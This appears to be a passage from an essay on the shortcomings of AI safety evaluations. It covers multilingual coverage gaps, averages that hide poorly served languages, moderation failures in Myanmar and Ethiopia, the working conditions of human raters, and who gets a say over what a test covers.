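More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters. An average across languages would hide this difference, much as a majority vote hides the views of a minority. For example, if accuracy rose from 60% to 85% in nine languages and stayed at 52% in two, the average would rise from 59% to 79%, even though speakers of the other two had gained nothing.

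Reporting only one kind of error can be even more misleading. A filter that never flags anything in a language never flags a harmless message by mistake, so it looks perfectly fair to that language's speakers while giving them no protection. Sabadin and colleagues found that the language a system handled worst could look like the one it treated best. They recommend publishing the gap between the best- and worst-served languages as a main result. They also think systems should detect harmful behavior, such as asking a child to keep a secret, instead of harmful words, but they haven't tested whether this works better. Two of the three researchers work at a company, Tuteliq.

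Tests by local speakers can find problems that translated tests miss. Sabadin and colleagues cite SEAHateCheck, a 2026 test for Southeast Asian languages, in which models were least accurate in Tagalog and had persistent trouble with implied hatred. Another project asked people to probe models in several languages, which made it possible to separate harms that are common everywhere from those specific to one place. Automated graders are a poor substitute for local speakers. In a study of 28 languages, language models had difficulty recognizing harm that depends on context, particularly subtle forms such as microaggressions.

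*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) also names the scarcity of multilingual benchmarks as a significant gap. Difficulty of measurement explains this gap better than it explained the one for dialects, because evaluators first have to find people who know both the language and the local forms of abuse. The AfriHate project has shown that this can be done, by building datasets of hate speech and abuse in fifteen African languages, labeled by native speakers. Companies also have less commercial reason to pay for such work in markets where they earn little.

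Poor coverage can have terrible consequences. An outside human rights assessment paid for by Facebook found that until 2018 the company did too little to keep people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Amnesty International reported in 2023 that Meta's moderation had failed to detect and respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the conflict in northern Ethiopia, while its algorithms spread that content further. Better tests could have warned the company earlier in both countries, though someone would still have had to act on the results.

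### The people who do the labeling

Safety evaluations also affect raters. Branford and Kraft write that the people who write and label test cases often face low and unstable pay, gig work, isolation, and physical and psychological distress.

Raters' working conditions vary, and published research probably describes the better ones. Rastogi and colleagues paid $22.50 for a session that took 37 minutes on average, or about $36 an hour, and hid each image until the rater chose to see it. Homan and colleagues say their raters' pay complied with living-wage laws, but they don't give the hourly rate, citing privacy.

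The work can be grim even when the pay is decent. The DICES raters spent a median of two minutes on each of 350 conversations, or nearly 12 hours reading attempts to make a chatbot misbehave. More than a fifth of the conversations were about race. The researchers sensibly treated very fast answers as one sign of careless work, but a rater who hurries through a conversation because it is upsetting can look careless too.

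An evaluation that treats the model as the whole system doesn't record harm to raters, because it examines only the model's outputs and treats the raters as part of the measuring instrument. If a developer has its raters look at twice as many violent images, the filter may improve and the safety score may rise, but the score won't reflect the raters' extra distress.

A developer could measure the problem fairly easily by asking its contractors for hours, pay and the amount of violent material each person saw. Yet hardly any of the launch reports in Reuel and colleagues' audit covered labor. The more likely obstacle is that publishing these figures could embarrass the company or lead to demands for better pay. Replacing raters with a language model would spare them the violent material, but also take away their income and remove their judgment from the test.

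### Labels without a say

The usual remedy for these omissions is to involve affected people in the evaluation, which has changed the content of some tests. For Multilingual HateCheck, native-speaking experts in each of ten languages wrote matching hateful and harmless sentences. They decided what the models had to tell apart, which gave them more influence than a rater has, though a language expert doesn't necessarily speak for the people the abuse targets.

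Raters usually choose from answers written by somebody else. One question in DICES was whether the chatbot had promoted things such as brands or celebrities, and a "yes" made the conversation unsafe, just as a "yes" to inciting hatred did. Google had reasons to care about endorsements, but the raters might not have listed them as a danger. They could tick "other" to report a concern that the questions missed. Rastogi and colleagues went further and collected 5,372 written comments, but they had already settled on three types of harm: bias, sexual content and violence.

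Critics therefore object that affected people supply labels but have no say over scope. François and colleagues call for more participation by the communities that AI harms most, but their report illustrates the problem. It came from a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy experts, and its research agenda informed France's AI summit in February 2025. These participants had a say over scope, but the organizers had invited them mainly for their expertise. If community members join such a project only after experts have fixed its questions, the result can be close to what Bo and colleagues call "human-washing".

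There is a fair case for letting experts decide part of what an evaluation covers, because most people cannot tell whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen, and a test plan based only on what the public had noticed might omit that risk. But experts can add such harms to a list without removing the ones that affected people propose.

Disagreement within communities is harder to deal with. The raters who labeled reclaimed slurs disagreed so much that no single member could have represented the others, and interviews suggested that personal history was one reason. Giving a community a say in what an evaluation covers may produce several incompatible lists, and someone still has to choose between them.

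*The Consensus Trap* describes jury learning, one way to avoid a forced consensus. An evaluator chooses the makeup of an imaginary jury and estimates how people like its members would judge a reply. The developer could still pick a jury that suited it, so publishing the verdicts of several juries would be more informative. Readers would then see that a Black jury would probably call the chatbot's cheerful reply about the lynching tree unsafe and a White jury probably wouldn't.
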